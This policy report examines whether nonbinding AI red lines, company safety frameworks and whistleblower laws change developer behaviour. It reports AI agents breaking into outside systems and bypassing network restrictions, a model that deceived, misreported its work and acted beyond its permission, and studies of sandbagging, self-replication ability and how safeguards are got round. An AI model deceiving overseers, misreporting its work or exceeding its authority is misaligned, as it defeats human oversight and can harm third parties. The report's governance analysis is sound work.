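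### What the law protects

Employees risk little by signing a letter alongside their chief executive, but a *whistleblower*, who reveals wrongdoing or danger that the employer may want to hide, can lose a career. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of shares in OpenAI by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down over the shares after press coverage, with little help from the law.

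Breaking a nonbinding declaration is not illegal either. No current law in California, no EU law and no leading federal proposal in the United States would protect a worker merely because she reported that a company had broken one. She has to show that the same conduct falls under something the law covers:

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they can report | Position in early December 2026 |
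|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, with the state's labour code | Employees | Breaches of the law, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework; also catastrophic risks, if the employee works on managing them | In force |
| EU AI Act, with the Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and others with a working relationship | Breaches of the AI Act | Protection has applied since August 2026 |
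| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Present and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Not passed |

Suppose an engineer in California discovers that her company's new model can copy itself to outside computers without help. The company has already crossed the Beijing scientists' line, which forbids that ability. Under section 1107 of the California Labor Code, a "catastrophic risk" exists only if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing something on a short list, such as evading its developer's control or giving expert help with a biological weapon. If the engineer's job includes managing such risks and she reasonably believes the model poses one, SB 53 protects her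 report to the authorities. If she thinks the model might kill 30 people, this part of the law does not protect her report.

An employee can more easily report her company for crossing a red line if the company has put that line into its own safety framework. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that breaking the framework is therefore a breach of state law, which any employee can report. A nonbinding declaration can gain legal force this way without any government ratifying it. But companies write their own frameworks and can revise them if they publish a reason. A company that fears reports from its staff also has a motive to keep the wording vague.

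The law covers deception somewhat better than replication. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An employee can therefore report a company that keeps such an incident secret, even if nobody has been hurt. LawAI also notes that the law does not protect contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour, and that the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though a dismissed employee can also sue.

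In Europe the engineer would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting the risk of uncontrolled self-copying could be a breach. The Whistleblower Directive sometimes protects people who go to the press, for example when they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger. Developers that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised not to retaliate against staff who give the authorities information about serious risks, but that promise is nonbinding.

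U.S. federal law offers much less. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it is unclear whether federal law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had warned the government in advance about the danger that led to the Hugging Face attack. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a Senate bill, would come closest to protecting people who report that a company has crossed a red line, because it covers dangers that no law forbids. Under the bill, a declaration might serve as evidence, since an engineer who can cite leading scientists on self-copying systems will find it easier to show that her fear was reasonable. The bill protects reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress. It does not mention journalists or campaign groups, so someone who sent documents to the organisers of the Global Call could not rely on it.

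Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not finished by 1 December. If neither the whistleblower bill nor the amendment passes before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

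Another federal bill could weaken the protection that Californians already have. Representative Lori Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act, which she and another House member introduced in July, would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If California's duty to follow a published framework disappeared, employees would lose the right to report a breach of it as a violation of state law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

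## What AI companies and governments have done under nonbinding commitments

California can require AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks because several companies had begun writing them before any law required it. Many of the same companies also made nonbinding promises to governments, at the White House in 2023 and around a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies that signed weren't chosen at random, so their record can't prove that the promises had an effect, though it may suggest it.

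The evidence that a commitment changed behaviour is strongest when a company starts doing something after it signs, similar companies that did not sign carry on as before, and the new conduct takes money or time. If rivals that did not sign change in the same way at the same time, a new law or an industry-wide scare is a better explanation.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect their *model weights*, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model. The promises were to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

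Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence, so a company may have kept its promise without saying so. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some signatories also build few models of their own, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment on model weights did not suit them.

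High scores are ambiguous too, because companies earned points for advancing safety research and supporting education about AI, which large technology companies might well have done anyway. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Two of the items covered participation in a forum or similar channel for sharing information, so membership alone may have earned points. Four companies announced the Forum five days after the first signing, so they had presumably planned it before then, while they were negotiating the commitments with the White House.

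The study's biggest gap is that it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed, so it does not allow the kind of comparison Funk made between Swiss cantons. Wang and colleagues propose that signatories report after six months on what they have done, partly to show whether the promise changed their behaviour.

### Frameworks published for Seoul

The promises made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 are easier to test because they had a deadline. Sixteen companies agreed to them at the summit and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The companies said they would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds (quoted in *Frontier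 Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). This is close to a prohibition, except that each company chooses its own thresholds.

They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Three of them had one already. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind just before the Seoul summit. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) found only one more by September 2024, from a start-up called Magic. Several companies then published theirs within days of the Paris summit, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online tracker, listed 11 by early 2025. By the end of that year the position was as follows:

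| Safety framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published after it | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Only a related document | IBM, Samsung |
| None | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Of the 17 signatories that had no framework at the time of the summit, nine later published one. The deadline probably contributed to the rush to publish in February 2025. This rush is the best evidence so far that a nonbinding agreement with governments changed what AI companies did.

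Companies may instead have written safety frameworks because the EU was preparing a code of practice for AI developers at the same time. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that the code's second draft already included a commitment to adopt such a framework, which gave companies that sell in Europe another reason to write one. However, Mistral, which is based in Paris, still did not write one.

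The six companies that have not published the document they promised include all three Chinese signatories. One of them, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its earlier promise to publish a document was much easier to keep than a red line would be.

Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a framework, but publishing one is different from following it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed these frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. They found the commitments so vague that it is difficult to determine whether companies have kept them. If a company promises to stop when a risk is "unacceptable" but names no test result that would make it so, nobody can show that the company should have stopped.

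### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

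This is the clearest evidence that voluntary promises may not last. No international text or regulator called for the change, and the new condition suggests pressure from rivals. The condition also removes the promise when the race is close, which is when the model in *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that developers will give up most of their precautions. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

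The revision is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model at all if its risks stay above the threshold. That promise had no exception for competition. But the Seoul text did not assign anyone to decide whether a company had broken the promise, and Anthropic can change its thresholds as well as its policies.

The old pledge may still have had some influence. Anthropic could have kept the wording and quietly ignored it, as governments often do with treaties, but it changed the wording in public and accepted the criticism. Its leaders apparently expected breaking the promise to hurt the company more than withdrawing it.

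### Pauses after the attacks of summer 2026

Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work:

| Step | Date of announcement or report | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses internal work on its Astra model that does not meet stricter controls | 7 August | The company cannot rule out that Astra has reached the "Critical" level of risk in its own framework |
| OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release | 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face in July |
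| Anthropic reports halting external cyber evaluations and pausing riskier training for several weeks | 31 August | Apparently, break-ins by its models at three organisations during badly configured tests |
| OpenAI pauses other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | By 25 September | New misconduct by its agents |

OpenAI described the August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reports differ on what triggered the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that had bypassed network restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

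These pauses disrupted the companies' plans. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, and it later shelved a model it had meant to release in October. The pauses are therefore better evidence of restraint than a published document is. But they are poor evidence that declarations change behaviour, because incidents explain the timing much better. The Beijing statement had existed for more than two years and the Global Call for almost one, and neither had produced a comparable pause. The Call for Control appeared on 21 September, after the first three steps and a day after the incident that the Press Trust of India described.

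Government investigations may also have had some influence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, was investigating both companies, and a senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. These investigations gave the companies good reason to be seen to stop. OpenAI's staff had also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter three weeks before the August announcement, but it did not call for a pause.

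A nonbinding text, OpenAI's own framework, may have contributed to the pause of 7 August. It defined a "Critical" level of danger in advance, so executives already had a threshold to apply. OpenAI published the first version before the Seoul summit, so the framework's creation cannot be attributed to the summit. By August 2026, the framework was no longer purely voluntary because of California's law.

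On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Amodei's promise prompted Altman's, much as the students in public-goods games contributed when they expected others to. The pledges followed a summer of accidents, so they may also have been an attempt to regain public trust. They will be much better evidence once evaluators have started work and can report what the companies let them see.

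Companies sometimes hold back a risky product without agreeing to any common limit. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, but he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems in ways nobody intended.

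Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord creates no legal requirement or penalty, puts no agency in charge of compliance, and does not say who the auditors will be or what they must test. The accord is much weaker than the Beijing statement because it forbids no capability. A company may build a model that can carry out cyberattacks, as long as it monitors the model and keeps it under control.

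The administration set up a task force on AI, which had adopted its charter by mid-October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. It met the six companies on 3 December and agreed some dates with them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the details from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place.
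- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review its compliance.

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice, as the Seoul deadline did, but in early December there was only a timetable to judge.

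A company can meet the deadlines without changing its behaviour. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that many developers already have internal safety teams. Hiring an auditor would be more significant if the auditor were competent and independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments and could benefit from strict rules about who may provide them, but the accord does leave the question open.

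Microsoft and Amazon are an unusually good comparison group for the accord's six signatories. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. If the six signatories hire auditors by the deadline and Microsoft and Amazon do not, the accord will be a plausible cause. If all eight hire auditors, state law may be the better explanation, since Illinois has legislated for safety audits and California has created a process for validating AI auditors.

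Even a clear difference would not prove that the words alone had caused it. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, is one of the task force's four leaders, and in September an official confirmed that the agency was investigating several of the signatories. The companies therefore have a reason to please him regardless of what they signed.

Antitrust law could make the accord harder to carry out. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and set standards, and Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Farrell and Rabin took antitrust law as a sign that talk between competitors often works, but here it could discourage companies from discussing how to be careful.

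### Which red lines governments have put into law

Governments can turn a red line into domestic law without waiting for an international agreement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines how many had done so, based on laws, guidance and strategies published by 30 July 2026. It covers jurisdictions that don't host a frontier AI developer, including the EU, Brazil, Britain, India and Japan, and so leaves out the United States and China.

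Of the 127 prohibitions the researchers found, 90 concern what people do with AI, 24 concern what a system can do, and 13 concern harmful results. About half of the prohibitions on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities (about five provisions). This difference matters because a tester can look for a forbidden capability before a company releases a model, whereas officials can usually enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it.

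The red lines that have entered binding law mostly protect people's rights. The EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits scraping facial images to build databases, using biometric data to infer political opinions and, with exceptions, identifying people remotely in real time. Many of the other prohibitions concern manipulation or the safety of children.

The dangers in the Beijing statement have hardly entered the law at all. Schwab and colleagues found just one prohibition on helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capabilities. Several governments have written something about losing control of AI, but they describe the problem in different ways:

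- Ethics documents from the United Arab Emirates say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people.
- An assessment framework in the Australian state of New South Wales includes limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches.
- India's guidelines require human approval before a system takes critical actions by itself.
- The EU's code of practice tells developers not to proceed under certain conditions.

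The New South Wales framework comes closest to the Beijing line on self-replication. It is mandatory for state agencies but does not restrict the companies that build models. None of the 127 prohibitions specifies a capability level at which it takes effect.

This picture is a little too bleak because the research left out defence and national security rules, which may include some limits on weapons. Ordinary criminal law can also apply to someone who uses AI to help make a bomb. But existing law gives developers little guidance about which abilities a model must not have.

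Many of the prohibitions would also be hard to enforce. More than half do not say how anyone would detect a breach, and only about eight of the 127 name a monitor other than the organisation they restrict. The proportion with no means of detection is higher among absolute bans, at 27 of 39.

Declarations do not seem to have caused many of these laws. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions are most common where criminal law or online safety law already gave lawmakers a way to write them. The order of events sometimes rules out an effect, as when the European Commission proposed banning some kinds of social scoring in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's members adopted their recommendation against it.

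The study could help to show whether the Call for Control has more influence, because it records the law as it stood less than two months before the launch. Six countries outside the EU are in the sample and among the first signatories: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories asked for mandatory testing before release, but at the end of July none of the six had a binding law requiring anyone to test a general-purpose model. If they pass such laws faster than similar countries that did not sign, that will be some evidence of the Call's influence.

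### Voluntary practice that became law

Safety frameworks quickly became law. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and METR helped to popularise the idea. The Seoul signatories adopted it in May 2024, and the drafters of the EU code took it up later that year. California made frameworks a legal duty for large developers from January 2026. The EU code is still voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties on risk, which can be enforced with fines.

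The code may also affect models sold outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues discuss the argument that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a developer would have to pay for a separate version to avoid them elsewhere. A sceptic they cite replies that much of what the EU requires is paperwork, which a company can give to European customers and withhold from others.

The Seoul commitments came before binding rules, as did the declarations on the North Sea and bank capital. But legislators could have copied the idea of published frameworks directly from Anthropic or METR. The commitments probably made legislating easier by persuading more companies to publish frameworks, since a lawmaker can then say that she is only requiring what responsible developers already do. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it influenced a vote.

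The White House accord does not merit the same kind of credit for the FRONTIER Act, because that federal bill is two months older than the accord. Crowell & Moring notes that the two share many principles, and the accord's text says that it may make sense "over time" to turn its measures into law.

Declarations can most safely be credited with only some of the nine frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit, because the EU might have obtained several of them anyway. Companies' internal messages could provide better evidence about the pauses. Dulles cited world opinion when he explained why America could not use the atomic bomb. If the messages show that an executive similarly cited the Beijing statement before stopping a training run, declarations will deserve more credit than the public record now supports.

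## Whether the evidence carries over to self-replication, deception and weapons assistance

Even if an executive does cite the Beijing statement one day, some of its prohibitions will be easier to obey than others. The studies of voters, students and armies suggest five tests of whether a nonbinding prohibition is likely to change behaviour:

1. *Can other people see the conduct?* Nixon seems to have held back in Vietnam because of the reaction he expected, and nobody reacts to a breach they don't know about.
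2. *Is the line clear?* The norm against chemical weapons has been weakest where governments could argue about what it covered.
3. *Do rivals gain if they all hold back?* In the game of restraint, a declaration helped only when a developer that trusted its rival preferred restraint to cheating.
4. *Does the potential offender care what the audience thinks?* Disapproval has little effect on someone who doesn't respect the people expressing it.
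5. *Can the people whom the rule addresses control the outcome?* Any citizen of Aargau could decide to vote, but a company may train a model with the best intentions and still get behaviour it did not want.

*AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum article by members of its council on the future of AI, gives a similar list of criteria. It says a red line should be clear and measurable, forbid something obviously unacceptable, and apply everywhere. The article mentions doubts about whether developers are technically able to comply but does not make this a criterion, although it matters a great deal for prohibitions on self-replication, deception and weapons assistance.

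| Test | Self-replication | Deceiving overseers | Help with weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible? | In tests, if the developer shares the results | Often not, even to the developer | Rarely, because conversations are private |
| Clear? | Fairly, apart from "approval" | No | The aim is clear, but help comes in degrees |
| Do all gain from restraint? | Yes for runaway copies, less so for the skills behind them | Yes, but delays are expensive | Yes, but safeguards turn away honest scientists |
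| Audience? | Mostly experts | Customers, staff and regulators | Nearly everyone |
| Control? | Partial | Weak | Partial, and very little once a model is public |

### Self-replication

A company that wanted to obey the Beijing line on self-replication would have to decide what counts as a copy and what counts as approval. Cloud software already starts extra copies of a popular model when demand rises. Nobody approves each copy, but an engineer approved the arrangement. By contrast, few people would say anyone had approved the copying if a model stole its own weights, rented a server and ran itself there in secret. In a harder case, a customer might tell an AI agent to keep a website running whatever happens, and the agent might install a copy of itself on a second server as a backup. The customer approved the goal but may not have foreseen the method. Drafters could avoid many of these disputes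 by banning only copies that the developer cannot find and shut down.

They would also have to choose between banning an ability and banning an act. The Beijing scientists banned the ability. Under the World Economic Forum's version, AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves", so a developer breaches it only when a system copies itself.

The best public measurements come from the British government's AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. Its researchers use a set of tests called RepliBench, in which models attempt simplified versions of tasks a runaway copy would need to complete, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent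 of the time.

The institute nevertheless thought that these models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. They were best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. A hypothetical model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of two early stages and a 30 per cent chance of passing each of two later ones would average 60 per cent per stage, but its chance of completing all four would be only about 7 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3). If it could try each stage three times without a failed attempt alerting anyone, that chance would rise to about 43 per cent.

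The tests are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. The AI Security Institute reasons that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate itself, but does not claim that a model that can do them all would succeed. When the tests don't settle the question, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. IDAIS put that burden on developers and suggested that they use "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". A developer whose model passes most of the component tests can no longer argue that the model is unable to replicate itself, and needs another argument, such as strong controls on where the model can run.

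The institute had seen no model try to replicate itself spontaneously. Developers were therefore complying in 2025 on the narrower reading, which bans the act, but the leading ones were moving steadily towards a breach on the wider reading. These measurements are more than a year old and predate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Breaking into another company's computers requires some of the same skills as installing a copy of a model there, though it is a different act.

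The wider ban would also be much more expensive to obey, because customers pay for agents that can rent servers, install software and keep it running. A company that removed those skills would lose business to a rival that kept them. Companies have little reason to cheat on a ban limited to runaway copies, since the developer of a runaway copy loses control of a valuable product and may be liable for the damage. The payoffs under that narrower ban resemble the friendlier version of the game of restraint.

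### Deception of overseers

The Beijing line on deception covers systems that could consistently mislead their designers or regulators about the other dangers, and it does not mention intent. If a model looks harmless in tests because the tests are unrealistic, its designers have misunderstood it, but it is debatable whether the model misled them. Most people would reserve "deception" for something more deliberate, and researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a model has acted deliberately.

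If a system consistently deceives its developer, the developer does not know that the prohibition on deception has been broken, and the more thorough the deception, the less evidence anyone has of it. Bans on voting late or using poison gas do not have this problem. Such deception also weakens the prohibitions on self-replication and weapons assistance, because developers rely on the same kinds of tests to check for them.

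Evaluators worry most about a form of deception called *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The AI Security Institute found that some models can do this when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs that models had done so unprompted, and found none. However, its researchers acknowledge that their methods sometimes mistake an honest error for a deliberate one and might miss some cases.

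Such mistakes matter when real deception is rare. Suppose a model fails 1,000 test questions, 10 of them on purpose, and a detector flags 90 per cent of the deliberate failures and 10 per cent of the honest ones. It raises 108 alarms, of which 9 are correct and 99 are false. Because more than nine in ten alarms are false, a developer who investigates them all may start to ignore them. A rival developer that heard about a single alarm would learn little about whether the model had failed on purpose.

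The best example of a company acting on a less demanding standard of honesty is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking for permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

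When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a model that had become better at finishing difficult tasks without stopping early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a "trade-off" and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and describing its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain said it was hard to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permission (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

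The case shows that a company's internal standard, written or unwritten, can delay a valuable product even when no law clearly requires the delay. It is weaker evidence about the effect of declarations, because Jain appealed to OpenAI's own standard and the Beijing line does not cover misleading a customer. OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers do not want an agent that misreports its work, and another dangerous incident would have been especially embarrassing after the summer's break-ins.

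Outsiders also learned little about the standard the model had to meet. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name. By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the OpenAI document reviewed in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The public can't tell whether GPT-6.2 comfortably passed the tests that GPT-6.1 failed or OpenAI relaxed its standard.

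### Help with weapons

Of the three bans, the one on helping people make weapons of mass destruction has the strongest support from existing norms. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already promise never to assist anyone, in any way, to do what it forbids, and no AI company is likely to argue in public that its products should help people make poison gas. A declaration would only need to extend an existing prohibition to AI, without having to persuade anyone that the conduct is wrong.

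A ban on AI systems that help people design weapons of mass destruction is hard to apply, because chemistry and biology textbooks also help. The Beijing scientists therefore ruled out only systems that "substantially increase" people's ability to design such weapons. Specialists call this increase *uplift*. It depends on the user as well as the system, since advice that greatly helps a beginner may be useless to an expert. The World Economic Forum's contributors, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Beijing statement, acknowledge that this makes the red line difficult to define.

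Measuring uplift does not settle whether it is substantial. In one of the AI Security Institute's studies, people without scientific training wrote plans for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan compared with those who used only the internet, with an uncertainty range of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20 per cent of people succeed with the internet, about 54 per cent succeed with AI. If only 1 per cent succeed with the internet, fewer than 5 per cent succeed with AI. The first increase sounds substantial. The second may not, but a government might worry about it more if many people were trying. Even someone with a workable plan would still be far from having a weapon.

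Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 shows how one developer handled this uncertainty. The model's safety document, *System Card* (2026), uses two thresholds. CB-1 covers abilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers abilities relevant to making new ones. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

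Whether this release crossed the Beijing line depends on two questions the scientists did not answer. The first is whether "AI system" means the model alone or the product with its safeguards, since a model that could help a weapon maker may be part of a product that usually refuses. The second is whether helping someone make a known weapon counts as helping them "design" one. Anthropic may also treat a model as having an ability as a precaution, without proof that it does.

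An earlier model came closer to the scientists' wording. In June, the system card for *Claude Fable 5* and a related model, Mythos 5, described an unsafeguarded Mythos 5 as able to "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although Anthropic judged it to be below CB-2. There seems to be little difference between significantly uplifting someone and substantially increasing their ability. Under Anthropic's policy, however, reaching a threshold mainly means adding safeguards, whereas the Beijing scientists wanted no such AI system to exist. A model can therefore comply with a company's policy while crossing an international red line.

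Safeguards also block honest biologists along with terrorists, a problem that the ban on runaway copies mostly avoids. In August Anthropic changed Fable 5 to block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that research organisations impeded by the newer model's safeguards can apply for special access. A competitor with weaker safeguards could attract some of these customers without intending to help a weapon maker, so each company has a reason to want a common standard and a smaller reason to undercut it.

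### Promises about what a model will do

All three prohibitions address states and developers, but the behaviour they forbid is a model's. A smoker who accepts a smoking ban can comply by not lighting a cigarette. A government that accepts an AI red line must influence a company. The company must then produce a model that behaves as promised, and it may fail to do so unintentionally. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI still had to investigate why its new model was less honest than the old one.

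Safeguards against weapons assistance have the same weakness. The AI Security Institute found ways around the protections on every system it tested, though getting past one model's safeguards took about 40 times as much expert effort as getting past those of a model from six months earlier. If a company publishes a model's weights, others can remove the safeguards and the company cannot repair them. A company can therefore keep a promise about how it will release a model much more reliably than a promise about what the model will never do.

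This difference also makes disapproval less effective. When observers know that careful companies can have accidents, they learn less about a company from a breach, much as the British participants cared less about legal limits that drivers could easily break by mistake. Observers can still judge the company's choices, such as whether it tested the model properly and admitted what it found.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much those choices can achieve. Suppose a company has trained a model with a forbidden ability. There is a 50 per cent chance that the company runs the right test, a 60 per cent chance that the test reveals the ability, and an 80 per cent chance that the company then holds the model back. The company therefore stops the model 24 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8). If a declaration persuades the company always to run the test and always to act on the result,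 that figure rises to 60 per cent. Only a better test would catch the other 40 per cent of dangerous models, and disapproval from foreign governments can't make the existing test more accurate.

Developers make the kinds of choices that a declaration could affect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that outside evaluators, including METR, tested the model before its release, which was the company's first since it called for pacing the frontier. A declaration might persuade other companies to allow outside testing before release, or to give evaluators more time.

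### Whether an imperfect line is still useful

Proponents can accept all of this and still argue that a stated line helps to produce the missing tests. The Beijing scientists asked for ways to measure their red lines to be developed before there was a meaningful risk that anyone would cross them. The World Economic Forum's contributors go further and want compliance to be difficult. They argue that a red line would not improve safety engineering if a developer could comply by filtering a model's answers. They would require a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. Engineers in other dangerous industries already produce safety cases.

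This hope is sensible, but it is hard to show that declarations have directed research so far. The AI Security Institute began testing frontier models in November 2023, four months before the scientists met in Beijing. The same fears may have prompted both the research and the declarations.

The argument that red lines give auditors specific questions to ask is more convincing. The signatories of the White House accord, for example, must still decide what their auditors should test. "Could this model copy itself to a computer you do not control?" is a much better question than "Are your controls adequate?" Published thresholds already let outsiders ask such questions. When Anthropic gave Opus 5 lighter biology safeguards than Fable 5 despite their similar abilities, thezvi asked in *Claude Opus 5* why Fable needed the stricter ones. Opus 5.5, the next model in the series, had Fable's safeguards.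 Nobody has shown that the criticism caused the change, but critics would have had less to criticise without the published thresholds.

Proponents also see a declaration as a draft of a treaty. The Hague ban on gas shells failed in its first war, yet later negotiators built on it. An AI declaration could settle what counts as a copy or an approval before governments have to agree on penalties. It would do this better if its drafters attached worked examples of words like "substantially".

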